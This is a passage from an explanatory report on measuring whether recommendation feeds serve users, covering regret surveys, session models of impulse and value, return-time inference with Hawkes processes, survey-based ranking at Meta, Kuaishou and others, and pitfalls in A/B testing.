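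*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) instead asked people about their intended use as they entered each app, before the session could influence the answer. The options were purposes, such as browsing social media or having no specific goal, but an operator could also ask how many minutes people planned to spend. However, the question may change the session. In an experiment described in *Before You Scroll Again*, even a short wait before an app opened made people open it less often. An operator could check for this by comparing the sessions of people it asked with those of a random group it did not ask.

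The gap shows how many items people did not want, but not whether the visit was worthwhile. For a visit with 10 wanted items, 4 unwanted ones and an outside option worth 1 per item, the net value is 16 if each wanted item is worth 3, but only 1 if each is worth 1.5.

For the same reason, an operator should not try to minimise regretted use. Someone who never visits has no regretted use, so the operator could do this by driving everyone away. The target can also be wrong for people who stay. In the earlier example where value rises with moreishness, the user is best off when she takes 0.4 unwanted items per visit rather than none.

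### Satisfaction after short and long sessions

An operator can also ask people after a session whether it was worth their time and compare the answers across session lengths. Theorem 5.1 in Kleinberg and colleagues' paper describes the pattern to expect if the answers are noisy estimates of net utility.

Suppose q is 0.5, p is 0.75, v is 3 and W is 1. A user whose session had two items either wanted both, for a net gain of 4, or wanted only the first and took the second on impulse, for a net gain of 2 − 1 = 1. The odds of these two cases are q to p, or 2 to 3, so her expected net utility is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The same reasoning gives the figures for longer sessions.

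| Items in the session | Items she wanted, on average | Enjoyment (v × items wanted) | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 8.5 | −1.5 |

However long the session, she wanted fewer than 3 of the items on average, while every item costs her 1 in lost time. An operator that saw satisfaction rise slightly and then fall could conclude that its content was valuable but also very moreish. In general, the pattern depends on whether span or moreishness is greater:

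- If span is greater, satisfaction rises with length once sessions are long enough. It rises at every length if an item is worth more than twice the outside option.
- If moreishness is greater, satisfaction falls once sessions are long enough. It falls at every length if an item is worth less than twice the outside option.
- If they are equal, each additional item in a session means half an additional wanted item on average. Satisfaction then rises with length only if an item is worth more than twice the outside option.

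The survey question has to make people consider what else they could have done. If the user in the table reported only how much she enjoyed herself, her answers would match the enjoyment column, which rises with every item, including the ones she would rather have skipped.

Even when satisfaction is correctly measured as rising with session length, an operator that makes sessions longer can leave the user worse off. If p were 0.45 in this example, satisfaction would rise with length throughout, but increasing p from 0.3 to 0.45 would reduce the user's average net utility from 3.6 to 3.2. Within one feed, longer sessions tend to be the ones where her interest lasted longer, whereas extra moreishness adds only unwanted items.

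Differences between users can also produce a misleading rise in average satisfaction. Suppose Ann never continues on impulse and has a span of 0.8, while Ben wants exactly one item per visit and has a moreishness of 0.5. For both, v is 3 and W is 1. Ann gains 2 from every item, but Ben gains 2 from the first and loses 1 on each later one. If they visit equally often and the operator pools their answers, average satisfaction rises from 2.0 for one-item sessions to 3.0 for three-item sessions and 6.7 for five-item sessions, because most of the long sessions are Ann's. The pooled figures don't show that longer sessions are worse for Ben.

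An operator can avoid this by comparing each person's long sessions with their short ones, if it has enough answers about both kinds of session. In *Before You Scroll Again*, stable differences between people accounted for only about 20% of the variation in regret. The rest was between sessions of the same person, so an operator would have plenty of variation to study.

### The people who stop visiting

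Surveys inside an app miss people who have stopped opening it. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend looking at how many people visit as well as how long visitors stay. They illustrate this with a population whose outside options are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Span is 0.5, and value rises with moreishness as v = 1 + 0.7p. The table applies the session formulas to this population, counting net utility as zero for people who stay away.

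| Moreishness (p) | Session length among visitors | Share who visit | Net utility per visitor | Net utility per person in the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 99% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 38% | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 4% | 0.06 | 0.00 |

An A/B test that counted only visitors would favor the more moreish feed at every step. Even a perfectly accurate survey of visitors would not reveal the harm in the step from 0.3 to 0.5, because their average satisfaction does not change. Those who still come are worse off than before, but the people who gained least have left, which keeps the average up. Measuring consumption across the whole population would not reveal the harm either, because it is 2.4 items per person at both levels.

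The operator needs to assign people to the two versions before they open the app, and to count everyone it assigned, including those who never visit. It can then compare the share who visit on a given day, or how often each person visits.

Longer sessions and fewer visits suggest that the feed has become worse for people, but they do not prove that moreishness is the cause, since needlessly long tutorials could have the same effect. If visits do not fall, that is weaker evidence that the feed is no worse, because naive users keep visiting a feed that makes them worse off, and habit may bring others back. Even people who learn from experience need several bad visits before they change their behaviour, so early in a test the operator may see longer sessions and no drop in visits.

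### Who answers and when

Few people answer surveys in a feed. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a satisfaction question appeared on about 0.5% of video views at Kuaishou and that users clicked on it less than 2% of the time, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produced an answer.

Low response rates would matter less if everyone were equally likely to respond. Suppose half of a service's users are satisfied, and 2% of the satisfied users answer a survey, compared with 0.5% of the dissatisfied ones. Then 80% of the answers come from satisfied users. In an A/B test, this bias cancels out only if it is the same in both groups. It may differ, because a more absorbing feed may make people less willing to stop and answer.

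A common remedy is to give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely respond. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, did this for surveys on a large social media platform. They used age, region, time on the platform and past engagement to estimate how likely each user was to respond. After weighting, respondents differed from the intended sample by less than 0.1 standard deviations on every characteristic used in the estimate.

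Weighting works only if people with similar records would give similar answers. The contented viewer and the impulsive viewer each watched for 30 minutes, so they have the same record. If the impulsive viewer scrolls past the question, weighting will not make up for her missing answer.

The choice of which views to survey can also distort a comparison. Kuaishou asked its question only after a user had watched at least 7 seconds or half of a video. If a new feed gets people to watch 7 seconds of videos they would previously have skipped, the two groups in the test will rate different kinds of video. Bakhshi and colleagues avoided this by surveying a random selection of recommendations, whether or not the user had watched them. But any sample of views gives more weight to people who watch many videos, so an operator that wants to know about the average person has to correct for that.

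Asking people promptly reduces memory errors. Bakhshi and colleagues asked their question immediately after the video and showed a thumbnail that users could replay. *Before You Scroll Again* discarded answers that came more than an hour after a session and found almost no relation between delay and regret. This suggests that short delays have little effect on reported regret, but it does not show that people remembered their intentions correctly. Because guilt about leisure may fade, an operator could also ask some people again after a day or a month.

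### How long a test should run

A short test can lead to the wrong conclusion even if every measurement in it is accurate. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, shows this with a model in which new users continually arrive and existing ones leave. Better recommendations make a user less likely to leave, but the likelihood also depends on traits the system cannot observe.

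In Ma's simulation, a new algorithm raises the quality of recommendations from 0.25 to about 0.44 for one group of users and lowers it from 0.75 to about 0.70 for another. In a one-period test, the new algorithm looks better because average quality rises from 0.625 to 0.637 and the share of users who leave falls from 14.1% to 13.6%. The number of users grows for two periods and stays above its old level until the seventh, but eventually settles about 3.5% below where it started.

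The group that gains is small at first and grows quickly. The larger group loses little in each period, but its losses accumulate for longer and eventually outweigh the gains. The developer could have noticed the problem by examining the groups separately, since the system can tell them apart. Ma's model is theoretical and does not include impulse. It measures quality by short-term signals such as clicks, so this source of error would remain even if those signals were good measures of what people want.

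There is little evidence on how long a test needs to be. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) found little or no published research on how long a change to a recommender takes to affect people's experience, or how long the effect lasts. It describes a news recommendation platform with continuing users, whom researchers must survey before, during and after each study. Kuaishou's test ran for 7 days and Bakhshi and colleagues' test for 14. Both were shorter than the several weeks that habit affected phone use in the screen-time experiment.

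### Published comparisons

Several companies have recently published A/B tests that report engagement alongside another measure. Kuaishou and Meta tested rankings trained on survey answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a test with more than 10 million users. *MSN* (2026) tested a new ranking model for search on the video app Douyin and measured active days, a form of participation. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) tested a new way to predict how long people will watch each video.

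| Test | Engagement | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, one of two settings | Time in app +0.40% | 7-day retention measure +0.04%, satisfied answers +0.93%, dissatisfied answers −0.65% |
| Meta | Total engagement +5.2% | High survey ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% |
| *MSN* | Watch time per user +0.30% | Active days +0.05% |
| *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* | Videos per session +9.26%, total viewing time −0.03% | Likes +0.10%, dislikes −8.34% |

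The Kuaishou and Meta results show that a platform can increase engagement and satisfaction together, but not that the two usually rise together. Both companies had designed their changes to improve survey answers, and companies are probably more likely to publish successes than failures. Meta also found that its earlier rules for inferring interests from behaviour were often wrong. Only 48.3% of the videos these rules identified as matching a user's interests did so according to the surveys.

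In the watch-time test, people watched about 31 videos per session instead of 28.5, but their sessions may not have been longer in minutes. Total viewing time hardly changed, so they may have spent less time on each video or made fewer visits. In the session model, length is the number of items, and every item takes the same time. If the length of items changes, an operator should measure the outside option in minutes, or it will mistake a run of shorter videos for a greater loss of time.

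Other researchers still treat viewing time as proof of quality. *MTRec* (2025) points out that a click does not mean a user was satisfied with a video. It then reports that its method increased average viewing time by about 7% on a short-video platform and concludes that recommendations improved. They may have improved, but a feed that was harder to stop watching would also have increased viewing time.

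The survey questions in these tests are also poorly suited to detecting overlong sessions, because they are about single videos. Kuaishou asked whether users were satisfied with a video, and Meta asked how well a video matched their interests. Li and colleagues defend their question by showing that engagement was higher when users said they were satisfied than when they said they were dissatisfied. That is a sensible check that people understood the question, but an operator that trusted surveys only when they agreed with behaviour could never use them to discover that behaviour was misleading.

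Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions: whether a video was worth the user's time, whether it matched her interests, and how likely she was to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question had more than 58,000 answers from users in 18 countries. Answers to the question about returning predicted whether people came back the next day better than answers to the other two questions or engagement signals did.

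But people can expect to return to something they wish they could leave alone. Answers about expecting to return and about time well spent were only moderately correlated, at 0.63 overall. The correlation averaged 0.69 for content such as learning and do-it-yourself videos, and 0.51 for subjects such as celebrities and fashion. The question that best predicts whether people return may be the wrong one for an operator who wants to know whether they are glad they came.

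## Inferring value from when people come back

Surveys reach few users, but a service records when every user visits. In the session model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so visits are better evidence of considered preference than the time spent on them. Someone who loses an hour to a feed on Monday can take that into account when she decides whether to open it again on Tuesday. If she comes back, she probably thinks Monday's visit was worthwhile.

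In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) turned this idea into a method for ranking items. They accept that people also open apps on impulse, but assume that impulse wears off sooner. So a visit full of tempting items may bring a user back within hours, while a useful visit keeps her chance of returning higher for days. The service can then estimate how much she valued a visit from how long its effect lasts.

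### A visit rate with two parts

The method uses a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. Here the events are visits. A user's base rate μ is how often she would visit if no earlier visit were influencing her. Each past visit adds to this rate, and the addition shrinks over time.

In the simplest version, a visit that took place s time units ago adds αβe^(−βs) to the current rate. The strength α is the average number of further visits that it directly triggers, and β determines how quickly the effect fades. Agarwal and colleagues give each visit two such effects:

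added rate = α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

The impulsive effect has strength α₁ and the value-driven effect has strength α₂. The impulsive effect fades faster, so β₁ is greater than β₂.

Both strengths depend on what the user saw. A vector (a list of numbers) describes each item's features, and the average of these vectors describes the session. The user has two vectors, one for what she finds moreish and one for what she finds valuable. The service measures how well a session matches each of them by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the products. In the researchers' experiments, a match ranges from −1 to 1 and the strength is (match + 1)/4, which is at most 0.5. Visits would multiply indefinitely if each one triggered more than one further visit on average, and this limit prevents that.

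Suppose the decay rate is 4 for the impulsive effect and 1 for the value-driven effect. A moreish session has an impulsive strength of 0.4 and a value-driven strength of 0.1, while a useful session has strengths of 0.1 and 0.4. Each triggers 0.5 further visits on average, so counting returns would not distinguish them. The table shows how much each session adds to the visit rate over time.

| Time since the session | Added by the moreish session | Added by the useful session |
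|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The moreish session adds more for about the first 0.46 time units (11 hours if one unit is a day), and the useful session adds more after that. An analyst who knows the decay rates can recover the strengths from this pattern. For the moreish session, the initial addition gives 4α₁ + α₂ = 1.7 and the total number of triggered visits gives α₁ + α₂ = 0.5. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 3α₁ = 1.2, so α₁ is 0.4 and α₂ is 0.1.

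The service then ranks items only by how well they match the user's value vector. By this measure, the useful session scores 0.6 and the moreish one −0.6. Agarwal and colleagues represent an engagement ranking by adding the two matches, which would score both sessions 0.

### When the two effects can be separated

In practice, the analyst does not know the decay rates. She has to estimate them, along with the base rate and both user vectors, from the times of the visits and the content of each one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that only one set of values can produce a given pattern of visits if the two decay rates differ and three assumptions hold:

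- The service knows the features of every item, and the strengths depend on the matches through a known linear formula.
- The sessions vary enough to cover every feature, and for at least one short interval the user would see the same content whenever she arrived.
- What the service shows at a given time does not depend on when the user visited before.

The proof first identifies the decay rates, then the user vectors. While the content stays the same, the added rate is the sum of two exponential curves. Two such sums can agree at every moment only if their decay rates and strengths are the same, so the analyst can recover both. Each session's strengths then give her one equation about each user vector. With 10 features, she needs at least 10 sessions with linearly independent mixes of features. If every session contained equal parts cooking and political arguments, she could not tell which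 of them brought the user back.

The usual estimation method, maximum likelihood, chooses the values that make the observed visits most probable. Agarwal and colleagues also show that these estimates approach the correct values as the data grow.

The third assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Most recommenders learn from every visit, and a service might show its most tempting items to people who have been away for a week. The timing of visits would then affect the content as well as being affected by it, and the theorem would not apply. The theorem still applies if recommendations depend on the user's tastes, or vary at random for reasons unrelated to her past visits. An operator could therefore collect suitable data by showing randomly chosen items to a small share of users, though those users would get worse recommendations.

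Even if all three assumptions hold, the theorem only separates a fast effect from a slow one. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the slow effect reflects value, and this cannot be tested with visit times alone. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Experiments on a simulated user

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on simulated visits by one user at a time, with 1,000 items described by 10 features. Each session contained one to six randomly chosen items, so the simulation satisfied the assumption about past visits. The estimates became more accurate with more data and with a wider gap between the decay rates, up to the rates of 4 and 1 used above. When both rates were 1, the estimates of the user's vectors were very poor. At those rates, the two sessions in the example would each add 0.5 at first and fade at the same speed.

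The researchers also compared the ten items that best matched the estimated value vector with the ten that an engagement ranking would choose. They measured utility by the value-driven strength, and their method reached the maximum of 0.5. The engagement ranking lost almost half of this utility when the user's two vectors conflicted even slightly.

The size of that loss depends largely on how they built the catalogue. The items cluster around 10 perpendicular directions, and one cluster matches what the user values while another mostly matches what tempts her. As soon as the two vectors conflict, the tempting cluster has the higher combined score and the engagement ranking switches to it. The match between that cluster's items and what she values is about 0, so their utility is about 0.25. A real catalogue would contain many items between the two clusters, so the loss would probably be more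 gradual.

In another test, the researchers varied the share of useful items in the catalogue. The engagement ranking gave very low utility when useful items were scarce and higher utility as they became more common. Useful and tempting items have the same combined score in this setup, so the engagement ranking picks them roughly in proportion to their supply. The value ranking needs only ten good items, so its utility was 0.5 throughout.

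The method also needs a lot of data. To test the effect of the decay rates, the researchers used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. The researchers suggest pooling the records of users who behave alike, but this works only if those users also return for similar reasons.

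These experiments used a simulated user that followed the model exactly, so they show that the estimation works but not that people behave as the model assumes. The paper includes no test on real users.

### Other reasons for coming back

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep returning to a platform that does not serve their long-term goals. Their model excludes long-term addiction, but they expect return times to be a better guide to utility than engagement on average, even if the model is only roughly right. They cite earlier research that found a positive correlation between utility and whether users keep coming back over the long term.

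Habit is a serious difficulty because it also fades slowly. In the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues, a temporary cut in use still had an effect weeks later. If a visit today makes a visit next week more likely through habit alone, the method will count the later visit as evidence of value. Similarly, a notification sent the day after each visit can bring users back for reasons that have little to do with what they thought of the earlier session.

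These influences do not always distort the ranking. A commuter who has nothing else to do on the train may open the app every morning, whatever it showed her the day before. Her routine raises her base rate without favouring any item. Agarwal and colleagues suggest letting the base rate vary over time, which would also account for her visiting in the morning rather than at midnight.

The ranking goes wrong when habit or notifications depend on the content. If political quarrels form stronger habits than cookery videos, or the service notifies a user whenever someone answers her in a quarrel, she will return more often in the days after a quarrel, and the method will infer that she values them. An operator could check for the effect of notifications by sending them to only a random half of users and estimating the value vectors separately for each half. If quarrels looked valuable only among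 users who received notifications, they would probably not deserve their high score.

If an operator wants to know whether its service benefits people, even a cause unrelated to content is misleading. The commuter may have a high base rate because she values the app or because she has no book with her.

### Returning to a platform one wishes did not exist

Even people who return after careful thought can be worse off than if the platform did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, call this a product market trap. As a platform grows, people who stay away miss more of what their friends are doing. Eventually some of them join because being left out is worse than taking part, although they would prefer that nobody used the platform.

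Bursztyn and colleagues looked for such traps among more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first if other students kept their accounts and then if all participating students at their university were also asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants to deactivate together. Some answers could lead to real payments, so students had a reason to answer truthfully. The table gives the average among people who used each platform.

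| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user deactivates | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The user deactivates and others are asked to | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants deactivate together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Among TikTok users, 60% attached a negative value to the platform's existence on their campus, as did 46% of Instagram users. A researcher who asked only about individual access would conclude that both platforms make their users better off. The averages imply that being the only student without TikTok for four weeks is $79 ($55 plus $24) worse than four weeks in which nobody has it. For Instagram the figure is $53.

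The researchers also asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished everyone would deactivate. Fear of missing out was the most common main reason, given by 40% of these users for TikTok and 76% for Instagram. Others mentioned entertainment, information, convenience or addiction.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, points out that even a fully rational person with good self-control can be caught in the trap. In the session model, her friends' use of the app lowers her outside option W, because an evening away from it now means missing their conversation. The net utility of visiting therefore rises even as she becomes worse off overall. She returns deliberately, and a return-time model could correctly infer that she would rather visit than stay away while her friends use the app, but it could not reveal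 that she would prefer a campus without the app. The method might also give high scores to posts that people feel they have to see, such as discussions of parties they might not hear about otherwise.

A general dislike of technology companies or phones probably does not explain these answers, since only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without map apps, which the researchers included for comparison. In the earlier version of the study, participants put the chance that the Instagram shutdown would happen at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely gave the platform an even lower value. The study may therefore have overestimated Instagram's value because participants doubted the shutdown would happen.

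But the two ways of asking the question gave different results. In the payment exercise, 60% of TikTok users attached a negative value to the platform, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. Some students may welcome a month's break from TikTok without wanting it to disappear for good. The sample also contains only students, who share a campus social life that older users may not have.

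### Retention as an objective

Companies usually measure return more simply than Agarwal and colleagues do. They track the share of users who come back within a day or a week, or the number of days people use the app. According to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), Kuaishou's main measures in tests of a new recommender were time in the app and a seven-day retention figure.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform can raise its number of daily users by showing moreish content. In their equations, each visit directly triggers n = α₁ + α₂ more, those visits trigger n² more, and so on, so every visit at the base rate leads to 1/(1 − n) visits in total, including itself. The table compares three kinds of content for a user with a base rate of 0.3, with value measured by α₂ as in the experiments.

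| Content | α₁ | α₂ | Visits per time unit | Value per visit | Value per time unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Moreish | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Useful and moreish | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

If the platform had to choose between the useful and the moreish content, a rule that maximised visits would select the moreish content, even though it gives the user about a quarter as much value. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that content with slightly less value per visit can provide more value over time because people come back for it more often, as the last row illustrates. However, in these equations value is never negative and visits take no time away from other activities. If the extra visits displaced sleep or work, the user could be worse off in the last row than in the first.

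Some methods designed for long-term engagement do not try to separate impulse from value. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains a recommender on comparisons between two histories of user behaviour. A judge, either a person or a program, prefers the history in which someone visits more often and consumes more items per visit. Xue and colleagues interpret this pattern as satisfaction and describe their method as learning from human preferences. But the preferences are the judge's, and the method would reward making a feed more moreish as long as the user kept visiting.

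*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) assumes a closer link between returning and value. In its model, a user visits more often when her utility from recommendations is above a threshold and less often when it is below. The model also includes a variable for her level of interest, which keeps visits from increasing forever, but it has no separate impulsive effect.

Fast return is especially hard to interpret. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that users of a real platform came back sooner after longer sessions. The median time to the next visit was about 2.7 hours shorter after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. The paper treats earlier return as a step between deep engagement and retention, but acknowledges that the data do not prove cause and effect. Heavy users may simply have longer sessions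 and shorter gaps between them.

Even within one person's record, an early return may signal impulse. In the example with decay rates of 4 and 1, half of the visits triggered by the moreish session come within about 0.2 time units, compared with 0.5 for the useful one, so a service that rewarded quick returns would favour the moreish session. The type of activity is a more useful guide. In the same platform study, saving items and engaging deeply with varied content predicted long-term retention, while heavy shallow browsing was often misleading once the researchers accounted for how much people had been shown.

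Randomised tests avoid the problem of comparing heavy users with light ones, but they have found small effects on retention. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) tested a method for strengthening users' relationships with particular creators on 20% of users of Kuaishou's short-video feed. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper calls even a 0.02% gain in retention highly significant and says it reflects millions of additional active users. That number seems too high, since 0.021% of the 400 million daily users given in Kuaishou's other report is 84,000.

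*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test, with about 12 million users in each group, in which Pinterest changed its ranking to encourage people to revisit content. Clicks that Pinterest classified as revisits rose by 0.95% to 1.42%, and total time rose by 0.39%, but the number of people who spent time on the service barely changed (+0.01%). A platform can therefore increase measured revisits to content without bringing more people back to the service.

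The most encouraging field result comes from *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024), which studied people who hesitate over an item and then engage with it even though they do not want to. The study used signs of this behaviour to adjust recommendations on a video platform with millions of users, and next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%. This fits the premise that people are more likely to return when a service wastes less of their time. But the next day may be too soon to tell a considered return from an impulsive one, and Ma shows that an early gain in retention can later turn into a loss. A stronger test would follow the same users for several months and ask those who came back whether they were glad they did.

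## Ranking by value when tempting items compete

Return times are evidence about a whole visit, but the service has to rank individual items. It needs to estimate each item's value to the user. It also needs to predict what she will do when she sees the item next to more tempting ones, because a valuable item does her no good if she skips it.

### Reading common behaviour through a rare signal

The weights in a formula like X's reflect somebody's judgement about how much a reply should count compared with a like. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) propose using a rare but clear signal, which they call an anchor, to estimate what each behaviour reveals about value. They applied the method to Twitter notifications that recommended tweets. The anchor was a click on "See less often", and the researchers assumed that nobody would click this on a notification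 they valued.

An invented example shows how this helps an analyst interpret ordinary behaviour. Suppose an algorithm picks 100,000 notifications and the service sends some others at random. The analyst assumes that users value half of the algorithm's notifications and none of the random ones. Milli and colleagues made the same two assumptions, and warn that this step gives only a rough estimate. Users open 10% of the random notifications, so they should open about 5,000 of the algorithm's 50,000 unvalued ones. If they open 16,000 of the algorithm's notifications, they value the other 11,000, so an opened notification is about 69% likely to be one the user values.

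The anchor is needed to infer value from what people do after opening a notification. Suppose users click "See less often" on 200 of the notifications they opened. All 200 must be among the 5,000 that they opened but did not value, so they click it on 4% of those. If users marked 4,000 of the opened tweets as favourites and clicked "See less often" on 8 of them, a 4% click rate implies that they did not value 200 of the favourites. A favourite is therefore 95% likely to reflect value.

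Milli and colleagues fitted their model to three days of notifications. The table shows how likely a user is to value a notification, given one thing she did with it. Without data on her behaviour, the probability is 0.5.

| Behaviour | Model that ignores what people do before clicking "See less often" | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the notification from the phone's home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
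| Watching the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Staying on the tweet for more than 6 seconds | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Marking it as a favourite | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeting | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Staying on the tweet for more than 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.99 |

People often open a notification to find out whether they want it, so they click "See less often" more on opened notifications than on unopened ones. An analyst who ignored this would take opening a notification or watching its video as a sign that the user does not value it.

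In the full model, what a behaviour implies about value can also depend on the circumstances. When a user stays active for a long time after clicking a notification, the probability that she values the notification is 0.91 if she entered the app through it and 0.64 if she was already in the app. A formula with a fixed weight for active minutes would count the activity equally in both cases.

In the last row of the table, staying for more than 20 seconds appears to be better evidence of value than sharing the tweet. That may be true, but impulse could produce the same result. The method assumes that a user who opens a tweet she doesn't value is equally likely to click "See less often" whatever else she does with it. Someone absorbed in a quarrel may not stop to click it. If such people click it on only 1% of the tweets they don't value, 8 clicks in 4,000 imply 800 unvalued tweets, and the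 probability of value falls from 95% to 80%. The method will therefore tend to overestimate the value of items that people find hard to stop looking at.

Milli and colleagues considered using favourites as a positive anchor, but people also favourite tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. They did not judge their model by whether it raised engagement, because they wanted to measure value. They checked that the estimates were in a plausible order and recommended also comparing them with survey answers. Without that comparison, there is little evidence that the 0.99 estimate for lingering is right.

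### What platforms add to engagement

Much of what companies know about signals other than engagement is unpublished. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a one-day workshop for 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. It supports the participants' reports with public evidence where possible, much of it from leaked Facebook documents.

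They found strong evidence that ranking by engagement keeps people on a service. In a long-running Twitter experiment, for example, users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users. But participants generally believed that platforms can increase retention further by adding quality scores. A quality score is the same for every viewer and measures, for example, whether an item is spam, clickbait or abuse.

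Two experiments support this belief, and both would have been misleading if they had ended early. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-like. After three weeks watch time was down by 0.5%, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse, removing some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, with about 0.4% more post views, but after two years they were less active than other users. We would expect this if people gradually learn that their visits are worth less, though activity doesn't directly measure what they gain.

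Participants often found that quality and engagement were negatively related, especially for posts about politics or health. An operator cannot easily check this from what users saw. If a feed shows only items that score well on engagement or quality, it leaves out items that score badly on both, which makes the two look more opposed than they are. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants nevertheless thought the evidence for a negative relationship was often sufficient. Several platforms had found engagement more useful when it came from people who usually disagree. An internal Facebook study found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than comments that appealed to one side.

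Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items in their rankings. Since few people answer, these platforms train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Predictions this weak can still improve a ranking on average, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular user wants a particular video. Several platforms found that the same model worked better on some subjects than on others.

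Survey answers depend heavily on the wording. Participants said it is hard to get people to choose below 4 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly positive answers, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Platforms also tried different questions until they found one whose answers matched their existing quality scores. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can use an innocuous question in this way to justify a more controversial decision to demote content. A question chosen for that purpose provides little independent evidence of what users want.

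Buttons that let users control their feeds have a different weakness, because at most a few percent of users use them. Facebook found that negative reactions were about 0.5% as common as positive ones. But when it used them to predict what people would dislike, the share of posts that users called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%. This suggests that a rare negative signal can be informative. Facebook has continued to add such signals, including a "Not Interested" button for its short videos, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025).

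Multiple platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but that others were not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention. They report that ranking changes seldom have a detectable effect on users' overall satisfaction with a platform, and that effects on well-being are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Platforms can therefore measure improvements in survey answers about single posts much more easily than improvements in overall satisfaction or well-being.

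### Rankings trained on survey answers

Meta has since published two examples. In January 2026 it described how it ranks Facebook's short videos using answers to its survey question about viewers' interests. A small model predicts the answer for videos that nobody has rated. The main ranking then modestly boosts videos with a high predicted score and demotes those with a low one. Meta says users now see more high-quality niche videos and fewer that are merely popular.

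The new model finds 66.1% of the videos that match a user's interests, compared with 45.4% for Meta's earlier rules. It is correct about 63.2% of the videos it identifies as matches.

Bakhshi and colleagues used a similar design with their question about returning for more posts like this one. If the predicted probability of a positive answer is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost. If it is below 0.38, the video gets a penalty that grows as the probability falls. The system doesn't adjust videos in between because those predictions are too uncertain. In a 14-day test, "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%, a much clearer effect than the 0.03% rise in sessions per user, which had a margin of error nearly as large.

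These systems still depend on engagement, because the survey models take as inputs the main system's predictions of what a user will do. Suppose 70% of people who watch a certain kind of video to the end are glad they did, and 30% watch on impulse and regret it. If the two groups look the same in the other data, the model will give both groups a score of 0.7. The operator can learn from the surveys how many people are in each group, but not which group a given user is in. Li and colleagues at Kuaishou face the same difficulty, because they also combine plentiful behavioural data with a few questionnaire answers.

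### Enrichment, temptation and the outside option

Even a perfect estimate of each item's value would not be enough to choose a good recommendation, because the user may pick something else. One of the researchers behind *Recommendation and Temptation* once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of almost four hours, from Netflix's DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

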